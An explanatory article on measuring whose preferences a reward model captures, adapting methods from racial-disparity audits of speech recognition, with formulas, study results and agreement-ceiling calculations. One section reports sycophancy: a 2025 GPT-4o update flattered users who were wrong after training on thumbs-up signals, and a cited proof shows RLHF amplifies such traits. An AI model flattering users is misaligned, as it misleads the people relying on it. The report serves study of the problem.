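# Whose preferences a reward model captures: measuring group gaps with methods from speech recognition audits

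## Reward models, preference data and speech recognition audits

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which is higher for responses it predicts people will prefer. Companies that build the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use reward models in place of human judges, because training requires judgements of far more responses than people could read. Annotators judge a sample of responses, and the reward model is trained on these judgements, called preference data, which record which of two or more responses to a prompt an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a paid contractor, a user of the product or, increasingly, another AI model.

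Annotators have their own tastes, and a reward model fitted to their choices may predict the preferences of some groups better than those of others. Speech recognition systems have a similar problem. They make more mistakes with some dialects and accents than with others, and researchers in that field have spent years working out how to measure the difference.

### How developers collect comparisons

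Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made reward models common. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, last revised in November 2026) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions, then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

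The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, whose methods OpenAI reused for ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, gave them detailed written instructions, and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking breaks up into pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a second contractor would have reversed the label more than a quarter of the time.

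Companies now buy comparisons from specialist vendors in weekly batches, and Lambert treats a contract of about half a million dollars as a small one. Annotators typically see two responses side by side and rate them on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Before training, developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which response won. Chat products also collect preferences from their users, through thumbs-up buttons or by offering two answers at once. The shares of human and AI annotations in the data behind the latest models are not public.

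We learn less from such a record than from a label in a mathematics dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes preference data as judgements that people make under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and adds that two reasonable annotators may disagree. The preferred response need not be correct, only better in the annotator's judgement than the alternative. An annotator who applies a company's rubric is also reporting the company's preferences at least as much as their own. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an exception, the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 annotators in five countries were told to follow their own opinion and ignore any external rubric. Anyone who wants to know whose preferences a model has learned therefore needs to know what the annotators were told before turning to the statistics.

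### From comparisons to a score

Nearly all reward models of the standard kind rest on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. They supposed that every item in a contest has a hidden strength, a positive number p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. Writing each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, turns the ratio into a function of the difference between two scores. For a prompt x and two responses y1 and y2:

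P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives the first response 2.0 and the second 1.0, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73. The model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would choose the first response. A difference of 0 means an even split, 2 means 88 in 100, and 3 means 95 in 100. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction as 2 and 1, and a single score has no meaning on its own. A score of 2 on one prompt also may not be comparable with a 2 on another, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

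To build the model, developers usually take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number. They then adjust its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the average, over all comparisons, of the loss

L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

where y_c is the response the annotator chose and y_r the one the annotator rejected. With a gap of 1 in the annotator's favour the loss is 0.31. With a gap of 1 the wrong way it is 1.31. If 70 of 100 annotators choose the first of two responses, the average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.7, which is a score gap of about 0.85. So in principle the gap records how divided the annotators were. In practice, with one label on most comparisons, the model has to infer the division from similar cases.

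Some developers skip the separate reward model and tune the language model directly on the comparisons, most often with direct preference optimisation. The problem remains because the data are the same, but these models can still be audited. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) recover an implicit score from such models by comparing how probable a response is before and after tuning.

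### How a skewed score reaches every user

Once the reward model exists, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Left alone, this process would drag the language model towards whatever odd text happens to score well, so developers add a penalty (the KL penalty) on its distance from where it started. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result of this trade-off:

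π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y))

Here π_base is the probability of a response before training, π* is the probability afterwards, and β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring responses. Suppose that before training, a model answers a prompt bluntly half the time and gently half the time, and that the gentle answer scores 0.5 higher. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this gap means that 62 in 100 annotators prefer the gentle answer. With β = 1, the trained model gives the gentle answer 62% of the time, matching the annotators. With β = 5 it does so 92% of the time, and with β = 10, more than 99%. The model then rarely gives the blunt answer that 38 in 100 annotators preferred, even though the reward model represented their preference accurately.

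Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this. A trait becomes more common after training exactly when it is associated with high reward among the responses the model would have given before training. If training optimises only weakly for reward, it is enough that responses with the trait score higher on average. They study sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, but the theorem covers any trait that can be marked as present or absent, including a style of answer that one group of annotators likes and another does not. They also point out that optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward that originates in the data.

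An April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, showed how fast this can happen in a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the rollout. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that with so many people "a single default can't capture every preference". The skew was towards flattery and unrelated to any demographic group, but a skew towards one group's tastes would enter the model through the reward signal in the same way.

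Reward models play a smaller part in training than they did in 2022. For mathematics and code, developers now rely on automatic checks of whether an answer is right, and Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer sequence. RLHF now mostly handles style and preferences that are hard to write down, which automatic checks can't assess. The published recipe for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, still ends with a round of training that mixes reasoning problems with preference-based reward models. Groups of people seem likely to differ more over tone or caution than over arithmetic, so RLHF's smaller role does little to reduce the problem of whose preferences a reward model captures.

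### One pool of annotators, one average

The loss includes the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not who made the choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the assumption behind this, which is that annotators are interchangeable and that when they conflict, one of them is a noisy reading of a truth they share. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) objects that pooling many evaluators' comparisons produces a single score that depends on who was sampled and how the fitting weighs them, rather than a neutral human preference. A 70–30 split leads to the same score gap whether the people are all nearly indifferent or belong to two groups with firm and opposite tastes.

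Information about who gave each rating is often lost before a reward model is trained. Nvidia first released its preference dataset HelpSteer2 with only the mean of five annotators' scores for each response. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) notes that a later update added the individual annotations. Individual annotations help an auditor only if something is known about the annotators, and Mire and colleagues find little such information for most reward datasets.

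Developers then test the finished model in the same pooled way. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks as the person did. Most papers call this accuracy. Suppose a test has 1,000 comparisons, 900 from a large group and 100 from a small one. The model agrees with the large group 76% of the time and with the small group 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. The overall rate is 74%, which looks fine. If agreement with the small group fell to 46%, worse than chance, the overall rate would drop by only one point.

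In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) criticizes RewardBench, a standard test on which the best reward models exceed 95%, because a model can score that high and still have social biases nobody has looked for. Some of RewardBench's "preferences" also do not come from people. Its makers paired the output of a strong language model with that of a weaker one and counted the strong model's output as the winner. A reward model can do very well on such pairs without having captured any group's preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, cites earlier studies in which models systematically mispredicted minority annotators while doing well on the majority.

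Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, ran one test of how well their reward models predicted the choices of new annotators. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Agreement was 69.6% for the contractors left out, against 72.4% for those whose choices were used in training. This small drop suggests that the models work nearly as well for new annotators from the same hiring pool, but the test did not include people outside that pool. Ouyang and colleagues also state that their contractors do not represent everyone who would use the model.

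The agreement rate is also limited, because it measures which response scores higher but not by how much. The gap matters in training with a KL penalty, where, as the blunt and gentle answers showed, its size determines how much of the minority's preference survives. Yang argues that only rankings matter, because any two reward models with the same rankings will produce the same trained language model. That is too strong for training with a KL penalty, though it is right when a developer simply generates several responses and keeps the one that scores highest.

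### Word error rate and the audit by group

Speech recognition has a simpler yardstick. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, a study of five commercial recognisers, use the field's standard measure, the word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

N is the number of words in a human transcript, which is treated as correct. S is the number of those words that the recogniser replaced with others, D the number it deleted and I the number of words it inserted. One speaker in their recordings said, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name." Suppose a recogniser returned "well at the time it was in Carolina Enterprise but it changed name". It replaced "that" with "the", inserted "in" and deleted "done". With three errors and 13 words in the transcript, the WER is 3/13, or 0.23.

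The speaker's "done changed" belongs to African American Language (AAL), the variety of English spoken by many Black Americans. AAL has its own pronunciation and grammar. For example, "done" before a verb marks an action as completed, and a speaker may leave out a form of "be", as in "he a pastor". Mire and colleagues prefer the name AAL as the more recent usage, while Koenecke and colleagues write African American Vernacular English, or AAVE. Black Americans speak it to varying degrees, some hardly at all, so sorting recordings by the speaker's race produces different groups than sorting them by dialect. Many people who do not speak AAL hear it as careless or even offensive English. If some annotators hear it that way, their reaction can end up in the preference data.

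An audit by group runs the same test and reports the result separately for each group. To audit a speech recogniser, the auditor needs recordings, a trustworthy transcript of each and a group label for each speaker, and then computes the word error rate (WER) for each group with the same formula. To audit a reward model, the auditor would need pairs of responses, a record of which one each person chose and a group label for each person. Ordinary preference data lack these labels, so auditors mostly cannot reuse the training data and have to find or collect their own.

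Speech recognition audits compare word error rates (WER) between groups, and the same comparison can be made for reward models by using the agreement rate instead of WER. The results are harder to interpret, however, because preferences have no single correct answer. When a recogniser writes "in" where the speaker said nothing, anyone with the recording can confirm the mistake. A reward model that ranks a gentle answer above a blunt one is wrong only about the people who preferred the blunt one. A recogniser could in principle transcribe every speaker perfectly, but no single ranking can agree with two people who want opposite things. A gap in agreement between two groups might therefore reflect a fault in the model, a real difference in what the groups want, or more disagreement inside one group than inside the other.

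## How speech recognition audits found a gap and traced its cause

Most research on unequal speech recognition builds on a 2020 audit by Koenecke and colleagues, who tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on Black and white speakers. Those versions are long out of date, but *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, compared 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 and found that such gaps were not reliably shrinking. The 2020 audit's method remains more useful than its figures. After finding a gap, the auditors tried to work out which part of the recogniser caused it. Later researchers re-examined the same recordings and found a problem with them.

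### Matching the speakers

The audio came from two sets of interviews that linguists had recorded for their own research. The Black speakers were in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which has interviews from Princeville, a rural, almost entirely Black community in North Carolina; Washington, DC; and Rochester, a mid-sized city in New York State. The white speakers were in Voices of California, in interviews from Sacramento and rural Humboldt County. Both collections came with careful human transcripts that the auditors could score the recognisers against.

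The auditors cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee speaks. This gave 4,445 clips by 73 Black speakers and 4,372 by 51 white speakers. Comparing these clips directly would have mixed up race with age and gender, which also affect error rates, so the auditors made a matched comparison, in which the groups are alike on such factors. They fitted a statistical model that predicts a speaker's race from age, gender and clip length, paired clips from the two groups that had almost the same predicted probability, and dropped the rest. That left 2,141 clips per group, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers, or 19.8 hours in all.

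The auditors also edited the transcripts. CORAAL's transcribers sometimes wrote "aks" when a speaker pronounced "ask" that way. No recogniser produces that spelling, so the auditors changed it to "ask". They also removed swearwords and fillers such as "um", which some systems leave out on purpose. Without these changes, some of the measured gap would have come from spelling conventions.

Averaged over the five systems, the word error rate (WER) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best, with 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's did worst, with 0.45 and 0.23. Black speakers therefore got worse transcripts from the best system than white speakers got from the worst. Black men had the highest error rate, 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women. The rates for white men and women were closer, at 0.21 and 0.17.

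In a 20-word sentence, these averages amount to seven mistakes for Black speakers and about four for white speakers. Koenecke and colleagues also found that 23% of the clips by Black speakers had a WER above 0.5, against 1.6% of those by white speakers. Someone dictating a medical note can fix a few words, but when half of them are wrong it is quicker to start again. The average error rate is less than twice as high for Black speakers, but the share of clips above 0.5 is about 14 times as high. The same average can come from a system that is slightly worse for everyone in a group or from one that fails completely for some of them. The cut-off of 0.5 is a matter of judgement, which is a good reason to plot the share of clips above every possible cut-off, as the auditors did.

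### Vocabulary, grammar and identical phrases

Recognisers of that generation had two main parts. An acoustic model matched the sounds to possible words, and a language model estimated which word sequences were likely. Either could have caused the gap.

Words missing from the recognisers' vocabularies, the simplest possible explanation for the gap, could explain very few errors, and no more for Black speakers than for white speakers. The companies do not publish these vocabularies, so the auditors collected every word that each system had produced in the study, 8,852 different words for Google. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words the Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words the white speakers said. The other systems' lists had similar coverage.

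Next they checked whether the Black speakers' sentences were harder to predict. The usual measure is perplexity, which for a text of N words is

perplexity = exp( −(1 / (N − 1)) · Σ log P(word i | the words before it) )

where the sum runs from the second word to the last. A perplexity of 50 means that the language model did about as well as a guess among 50 equally likely words, so lower is better. The commercial language models were secret, and the auditors used three public ones in their place. All three had lower perplexity on the Black speakers' words. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the figures were 45 and 55.

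This is odd, because GPT-2 did worse on the grammar of African American Language (AAL). Its perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". The auditors' explanation is that the Black speakers in the sample used fewer different words, 5,651 against 6,280, which makes a text easier to predict overall. That seems right, but it also means that we can't learn much from average perplexity about whether AAL grammar causes errors, because the average mostly reflects other features of the text and can hide higher perplexity on a few constructions.

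For the third check, the auditors searched the transcripts for phrases of five to eight words that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the", and found 206 matches. Since the words are identical, neither vocabulary nor grammar can explain a difference in errors. The gap remained in all five systems. Apple's WER was 0.28 for the Black speakers and 0.12 for the white speakers, and Microsoft's was 0.13 and 0.07. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because the companies had trained them on too little speech by Black people.

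"Racial disparities in automated speech recognition" describes the gap on identical phrases as equally large, which is true of the ratio, about two to one in both comparisons. The average gap shrinks from 16 percentage points to about 10, but short phrases seem to be easier for everyone, so the two figures are hard to compare. More importantly, the test included only phrases that white speakers had also said, so "He a pastor" is very unlikely to have qualified. The test shows that something in the audio is enough to produce a gap, but it can't show that grammar contributes nothing, because it leaves out the sentences in which the grammar differs.

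### Dialect density and the Rochester speakers

The auditors also measured how much AAL there was in 150 clips, 50 from each CORAAL site. A linguist who knew the dialect listened to each clip and counted the features of AAL pronunciation and grammar. A clip's dialect density is this count divided by the number of words.

The earlier WER example, "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name", comes from one of the Princeville clips. The speaker drops the final consonant of "at", begins "that" with a d, pronounces the r in "Enterprise" as a vowel, leaves the plural -s off "name", and puts "done" before "changed". That makes five features in 13 words, so the dialect density is 5/13, or 0.38. The average over all 150 clips was 0.11. Two other linguists each rescored ten of the clips, and their scores correlated with the first linguist's at 0.92 and 0.74, so the measure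 doesn't depend too much on who counts the features.

| Site | Speakers | Recording | Median WER | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 Black | cassette, 2004 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | digital, 2016 | 0.31 | 0.088 |
| Rochester | 13 Black | digital, 2016 | 0.20 | 0.047 |
| Sacramento | 17 white | digital, 2014 | 0.18 | not measured |
| Humboldt County | 25 white | digital, 2017 | 0.15 | not measured |

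Everyone interviewed in Rochester was Black, yet the recognisers did almost as well there as in Sacramento. If the errors came from race itself, or from anything that all Black speakers have in common, Rochester's error rate should be close to Washington's. The Rochester speakers differed by using AAL features only about once in 21 words, compared with once in 11 in Washington and once in five in Princeville. Across the three sites, the error rate rises with dialect density. The men's clips also had a higher density than the women's, 0.13 against 0.096, which fits the men's higher error rate.

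Race seems to matter here because it is correlated with how people speak, and that correlation mostly does not hold for the people in Rochester. A company that responded to the overall figures by recruiting more Black speakers could recruit all of them in places like Rochester without reducing the gap. Koenecke and colleagues had only 13 speakers there, however, so they avoided drawing conclusions about the whole city.

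### Differences between the recordings

The table also shows the study's main problem. Princeville has the highest dialect density, and it is the only site where the interviewers used cassettes. More generally, every Black speaker came from one collection and one side of the country, and every white speaker from another. Matching on age, gender and clip length doesn't remove these differences, because matching only balances the variables the auditor chose.

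Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, call the problem confounding by provenance. If the source of a recording correlates with the speaker's group and also affects the error rate, a difference between sources will look like a difference between groups. They tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on a larger release of CORAAL. Over whole interviews, Whisper's WER was highest on Princeville, at 33%, and second highest on Manhattan's Lower East Side, at 27%. The Lower East Side interviewers had used digital equipment but had not given the interviewee a separate microphone.

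On separate utterances, the WER for Princeville was 56%, about double that of two sites in Georgia with digital recordings. Li and colleagues then tested Whisper on a documentary about Princeville, in which residents talk about everyday subjects much as they do in the interviews, but with professional sound. On 316 utterances by Black residents in the film, Whisper's WER was 29%, about half the rate for the Princeville interviews.

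The cassettes may not explain the whole difference, because the people in the film are not the people on the tapes. They may have spoken more carefully in front of a camera, and nobody measured the dialect density of what they said. The contrast is milder in Washington, where Whisper's WER over whole interviews was 22% on reel-to-reel tapes from the 1960s and 20% on digital recordings from the 2010s, although WER on separate utterances was considerably higher for the old tapes. Li and colleagues also found that Princeville's transcripts were the hardest to predict for language models trained on the other sites. Princeville therefore has the most distinctive speech as well as the worst sound, which makes their effects hard to separate. And since CORAAL includes only Black interviewees, their study can't show how much of the gap between Black and white speakers comes from the recordings.

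Koenecke and colleagues had anticipated some of this. On region, they pointed out that Sacramento and Humboldt County have similar error rates despite being very different places, and that errors increase with dialect density. On equipment, they mentioned the cassettes, noted that dialect researchers often combine different kinds of recordings, and judged that the differences were unlikely to affect the main results. They did not test that judgment, and the documentary makes it hard to accept for Princeville. Princeville also weakens their argument from dialect density, because its recordings have both the highest densities and the worst sound.

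We can use the table to estimate how much of the gap remains after accounting for the bad tapes. Weighting each site's median WER by its number of speakers gives 0.31 for Black speakers and 0.16 for white speakers, a gap of 0.15, which is close to the published one. Leaving out Princeville reduces the gap to 0.12. Keeping Princeville but halving its error rate, which is roughly what the documentary would suggest, reduces it to 0.09. These estimates are rough because they use medians and Whisper is not one of the five systems, but they suggest that bad tapes inflated the gap and did not create it. The comparison between Washington and Rochester also holds, since both sets of interviews are digital and come from the same collection and year.

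Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024) tested the result another way in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, replacing the white speakers' recordings with recordings of young white speakers from six dialect regions. They used four newer speech models and 922 matched utterances per group. The average gap was 12.5 points, while the largest difference between regions within either collection was 7 points, so region is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Differences in recording quality could still contribute, because the new white speakers were recorded in a soundproofed booth. Their clips scored 3.0 on an automatic rating of audio quality from 1 to 5, compared with 2.3 for the CORAAL clips.

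Chang and colleagues also found that errors still rose with dialect density, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61, compared with 0.74 in the original audit. They used the same 150 clips as that audit, including the cassette recordings, so their result is not independent confirmation.

### Audits within a single collection

A better solution is to take all speakers from the same source. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of people from the Pacific Northwest, made under the same conditions, in which everyone read the same list of words in the frame "write ___ today". The tests, run in 2022, covered systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM. The average word error rate was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama (Native American) speakers and 23% for ChicanX (Mexican American)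 speakers.

So a gap remains when region, equipment and wording are the same, although it is smaller than in the 2020 audit. Reading from a list probably also makes people speak more alike than they would in conversation. The study's weakness is that it had only four speakers in each group, so one person whose speech is unusually difficult for the systems can shift a group's average by several points. The paper reports that the gaps were consistent across systems, but IBM's error rate was 21% for both African American and white speakers.

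The study traces the errors mainly to vowels. For instance, some speakers pronounce "caught" and "cot" differently, and the recognisers wrote "cot" for both. The study is decent evidence of a gap, but its counts are weak evidence about the cause. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers, and only 13 of them coincided with one of the three pronunciation features in the study's table. The corresponding number for white speakers was 10. The table therefore doesn't explain the other 600 or so extra errors on African American speakers.

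In *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2025) kept the source constant by comparing words within one set of tapes, the 1960s interviews from Washington. They studied two common reductions, "col'" for "cold" and "-in'" for "-ing". After they adjusted for the speaker and the word, a reduced pronunciation raised the WER by 2 to 4 points. Both pronunciations were on the same tapes, so bad sound is not a plausible explanation. But each reduction has a small effect, so the gap in the original audit must have come from many such features together, or from something else as well.

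### Sound and grammar

Grammar was part of the cause. Later in 2020, Martin and Tang, in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, studied a use of "be" that is particular to AAL. "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. This habitual "be" sounds the same as the "be" in "I'll be in my office", so the sound of the word can't explain any difference in accuracy. They labelled 3,350 instances in CORAAL by hand. Google's recogniser got 72% of the ordinary ones right and 33% of the habitual ones. The difference persisted after they allowed for background noise, speaking speed and errors in the surrounding words. The test with identical phrases could not have detected this source of error.

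In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) directly compared a feature of sound with a feature of grammar. The sound feature was again a reduced consonant cluster, as in "tes" for "test", and the grammar feature was a missing "is" or "are", as in "she happy". They ran five freely available recognisers on 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers.

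In all five systems, utterances with a missing verb had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher. A reduced consonant cluster made the recogniser more likely to get that word wrong, but it raised the WER of the whole utterance by at most 3.2 points, and that increase held up in every version of the analysis for only one system. When an utterance contained both features, their effects added up. Dialect density hides the difference between the two features because it counts each as one. In the original audit, the average clip had 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammatical features, so the score mostly measured pronunciation.

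The contrast may be smaller than these results suggest. Mojarad and Tang checked the missing verbs by hand, but they relied on software to decide which clusters were reduced. The software agreed with one human annotator on 64% of the words and with the other on 41%, and the two humans agreed with each other on only 60%. Mislabeled words make the two sets more alike and the measured effect smaller, so reduced clusters may harm recognition more than the study found. Mojarad and Tang also acknowledge that missing verbs are more common at some sites than at others and that they did not adjust for this, so some of those 10 to 14 points could again be due to Princeville's cassette recordings.

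They also observe that some recognisers wrote "tes" when the speaker said "tes", and the scoring counted this as a mistake because CORAAL's transcripts use standard spelling however a word is pronounced. This matters for preferences because it shows that even in speech recognition, what counts as an error depends partly on a convention someone chose.

### Using the same steps on a reward model

An auditor of a reward model can copy this procedure, starting by measuring the agreement rate for each group. The auditor should also calculate the rate for each person. A single comparison is either right or wrong, so only individual rates can reveal a minority of people whose choices the model predicts no better than a coin toss, the equivalent of the useless transcripts.

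The next step is to match the groups on age and gender, and also on the subject of their prompts, because one group may have asked about recipes and the other about politics. Fixing the content, by having both groups judge exactly the same pairs of responses, is better still. This helps less with preferences than it did with speech, because two people who see the same pair may want different responses.

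After that, the auditor should look for a trait that varies within the group and could replace the group label, as dialect density did for race. Suppose a reward model matches older people's preferences less often. If agreement falls steadily as familiarity with chatbots falls, and the model matches older people who use chatbots every day as often as it matches everyone else, then age was a proxy for familiarity. The Mojarad and Tang results suggest that the auditor should not build such a trait by adding up many small features with equal weight.

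Checking where the data came from is last in this list because speech researchers got to it last, but it should happen first. Matching cannot repair a comparison between contractors following a company's rubric and volunteers following their own opinions. Ideally, both groups would come from one collection with one set of instructions. Where that is impossible, the auditor can look for members of the same group in a second dataset and see whether the agreement rate changes. The Princeville documentary made this kind of check possible for speech.

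## What it means for a reward model to capture a group's preferences

When researchers say that a reward model captures a group's preferences, they may mean any of four things:

- The model agrees with the group's own choices between responses.
- It matches the group's opinions in surveys.
- It scores the group's dialect fairly.
- It favours text that is about the group or typical of it.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so auditors need to say which one they ran.

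### Four tests that can disagree

How often a reward model agrees with a group's own choices is the measure that needs the least interpretation. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calculates this rate for each group from PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people around the world talked to chatbots and rated the responses. It measures unfairness as the difference between the highest and lowest rates.

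Survey opinions require an extra step because a survey question has several possible answers and no chatbot response. Yang uses the reward model to score the question with each possible answer, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one by dividing e^score for each answer by the sum of e^score over all answers. The match, on a scale from 0 to 1, is one minus the distance between these shares and the group's actual answers.

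This test and the agreement rate can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose 55% of a group answers yes to a yes-or-no question. A reward model whose scores convert to 45% yes has a match of 0.90, but it ranks the less popular answer first and so agrees with only 45% of the group. A model whose scores convert to 99% yes has a match of only 0.56, yet it agrees with 55% of the group, the most any ranking could achieve. People may also want a chatbot's responses to differ from the answers they would give a pollster. For example, someone with firm views on gun control might still prefer a response that sets out both sides.

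One of the 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested did well on one measure of how it handles dialect and badly on another. They used software to rewrite RewardBench's prompts and responses in African American Language. The accuracy of RM-Mistral-7B dropped by only 0.02, which could easily be chance. But when the same model scored both versions of a response, it preferred the mainstream wording by 1.03 standard deviations, the strongest preference of any model in the study. On pairs that people had written, the preference was only 0.08, so the larger figure may partly reflect stilted software output.

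Neither of these results shows whether the model agrees with AAL speakers, because the correct answers came from RewardBench. If AAL speakers mostly want mainstream English from a chatbot, a reward model that scored both dialects equally would be fair to the dialect but would agree with its speakers less often than a model biased towards mainstream English. The evidence on what they want is mixed. Users preferred standard English in *Finding A Voice* (2025), a study of chatbots with an African American dialect and voice, although the paper suggests they may be used to it. The Black Americans in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025) wanted at least the option of using their dialect with AI tools. These findings are compatible, since people can want an option they rarely use. A reward model could suit both preferences, because it scores a response together with the prompt and could favour AAL only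 when the user seems to want it.

To test whether reward models favour text typical of a group, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with reward models. The average score was −6.02 for answers written as a non-binary person, −5.57 for a man and −5.47 for a woman. Yet for most of the reward models in the study, gender produced some of the smallest gaps in agreement with people's real choices. Both results can be true because the low scores went to answers that a language model wrote as a non-binary person, which non-binary people might themselves reject. Similarly, a reward model could give high scores to flattering text about a group whose members find it patronising.

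### The agreement ceiling

Of the four tests, agreement with a group's choices is most similar to word error rate (WER), but preferences have no equivalent of the reference transcript. As *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes, when annotators genuinely disagree, no single correct label exists to score a model against. Even a perfect reward model will therefore disagree with some people, and we can calculate how many.

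Let p be the share of a group that prefers response y1 to response y2. The reward model has to put one of them first. If it chooses y1, it agrees with a share p of the group, and if it chooses y2, with 1 − p. The best it can do is the larger of the two. Averaging over n pairs gives the agreement ceiling:

ceiling = (1/n) · Σ max(p_i, 1 − p_i)

A group that splits 90/10, 70/30 and 50/50 on three pairs has a ceiling of (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.70, so a 70% agreement rate is the highest any reward model can achieve for this group.

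The shortfall is the ceiling minus the actual agreement rate. It comes entirely from pairs where the model ranks the minority's preferred response first. On each of these pairs, agreement falls below the ceiling by the difference between the majority and minority shares, which is 80 percentage points for a 90/10 split and 20 for a 60/40 split. An evenly split pair adds nothing to the shortfall.

Consider two groups that both prefer y1, group A by 90 to 10 and group B by 60 to 40. A perfect reward model ranks y1 first and agrees with 90% of A and 60% of B. An auditor comparing only agreement rates would report a 30-point gap, larger than any that Li and colleagues found, even though the model made no mistake and neither group has a shortfall.

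Machine learning researchers encountered this problem before reward models were common. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) splits a classifier's error on each group into noise, which remains even for the best possible model; bias, which is systematic error; and variance, which comes from learning on a limited sample. The ceiling is then one minus the noise, and the shortfall comes from bias and variance. The paper proves that if two groups differ in noise, no model can have equal error on both unless it gets extra information or is less accurate than it could be.

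The formula for the ceiling assumes that the model can match the majority on every pair, which isn't always possible when a prompt has three or more responses. If a third of a group ranks the responses y1, y2, y3, another third y2, y3, y1, and the rest y3, y1, y2, then two thirds prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1. The model's scores put the responses in a single order, so they can't match all three majorities. The formula gives a ceiling of 67%, but the best ranking reaches only 56%. Such cycles, which are well known in voting theory, can't occur when each prompt has only one pair.

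### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

To estimate a ceiling, an auditor needs several members of the group to judge the same pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of annotators on the majority side in four datasets. It was 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2, 76% in PersonalLLM (where models supplied the scores) and 84% in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. If these were true ceilings, an agreement rate of 74% would be the highest possible on HelpSteer2 but 10 points below the ceiling on the Reddit summaries.

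But most of these pairs had few votes, and few votes make a group look more united than it is. If three people vote by tossing coins, one side always gets at least two votes, and the average majority is 75%. With four people it is 69%, and with eight it is 64%. HelpSteer2's 74%, from an average of 3.5 votes, is hardly above what coin tosses would produce. MultiPref's 63%, from four votes, is below the 69% expected from coin tosses, which suggests that the figure depends on how the researchers selected pairs or counted ties. Only the Reddit figure, from about 7.6 human votes per pair, is clear evidence that people agreed.

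One remedy is to calculate a second estimate that errs in the other direction by predicting each person's choice from the majority of the others. On average, the true ceiling lies between the two. The groups should also have the same number of votes per pair. Otherwise the group with fewer votes will appear to have a higher ceiling, and so a larger shortfall, even if the model captures both groups' preferences equally well. Where each pair has only one vote, as in most of InstructGPT's data, the auditor can't estimate a ceiling directly. PRISM has the same limitation, because its participants rated responses to their own prompts.

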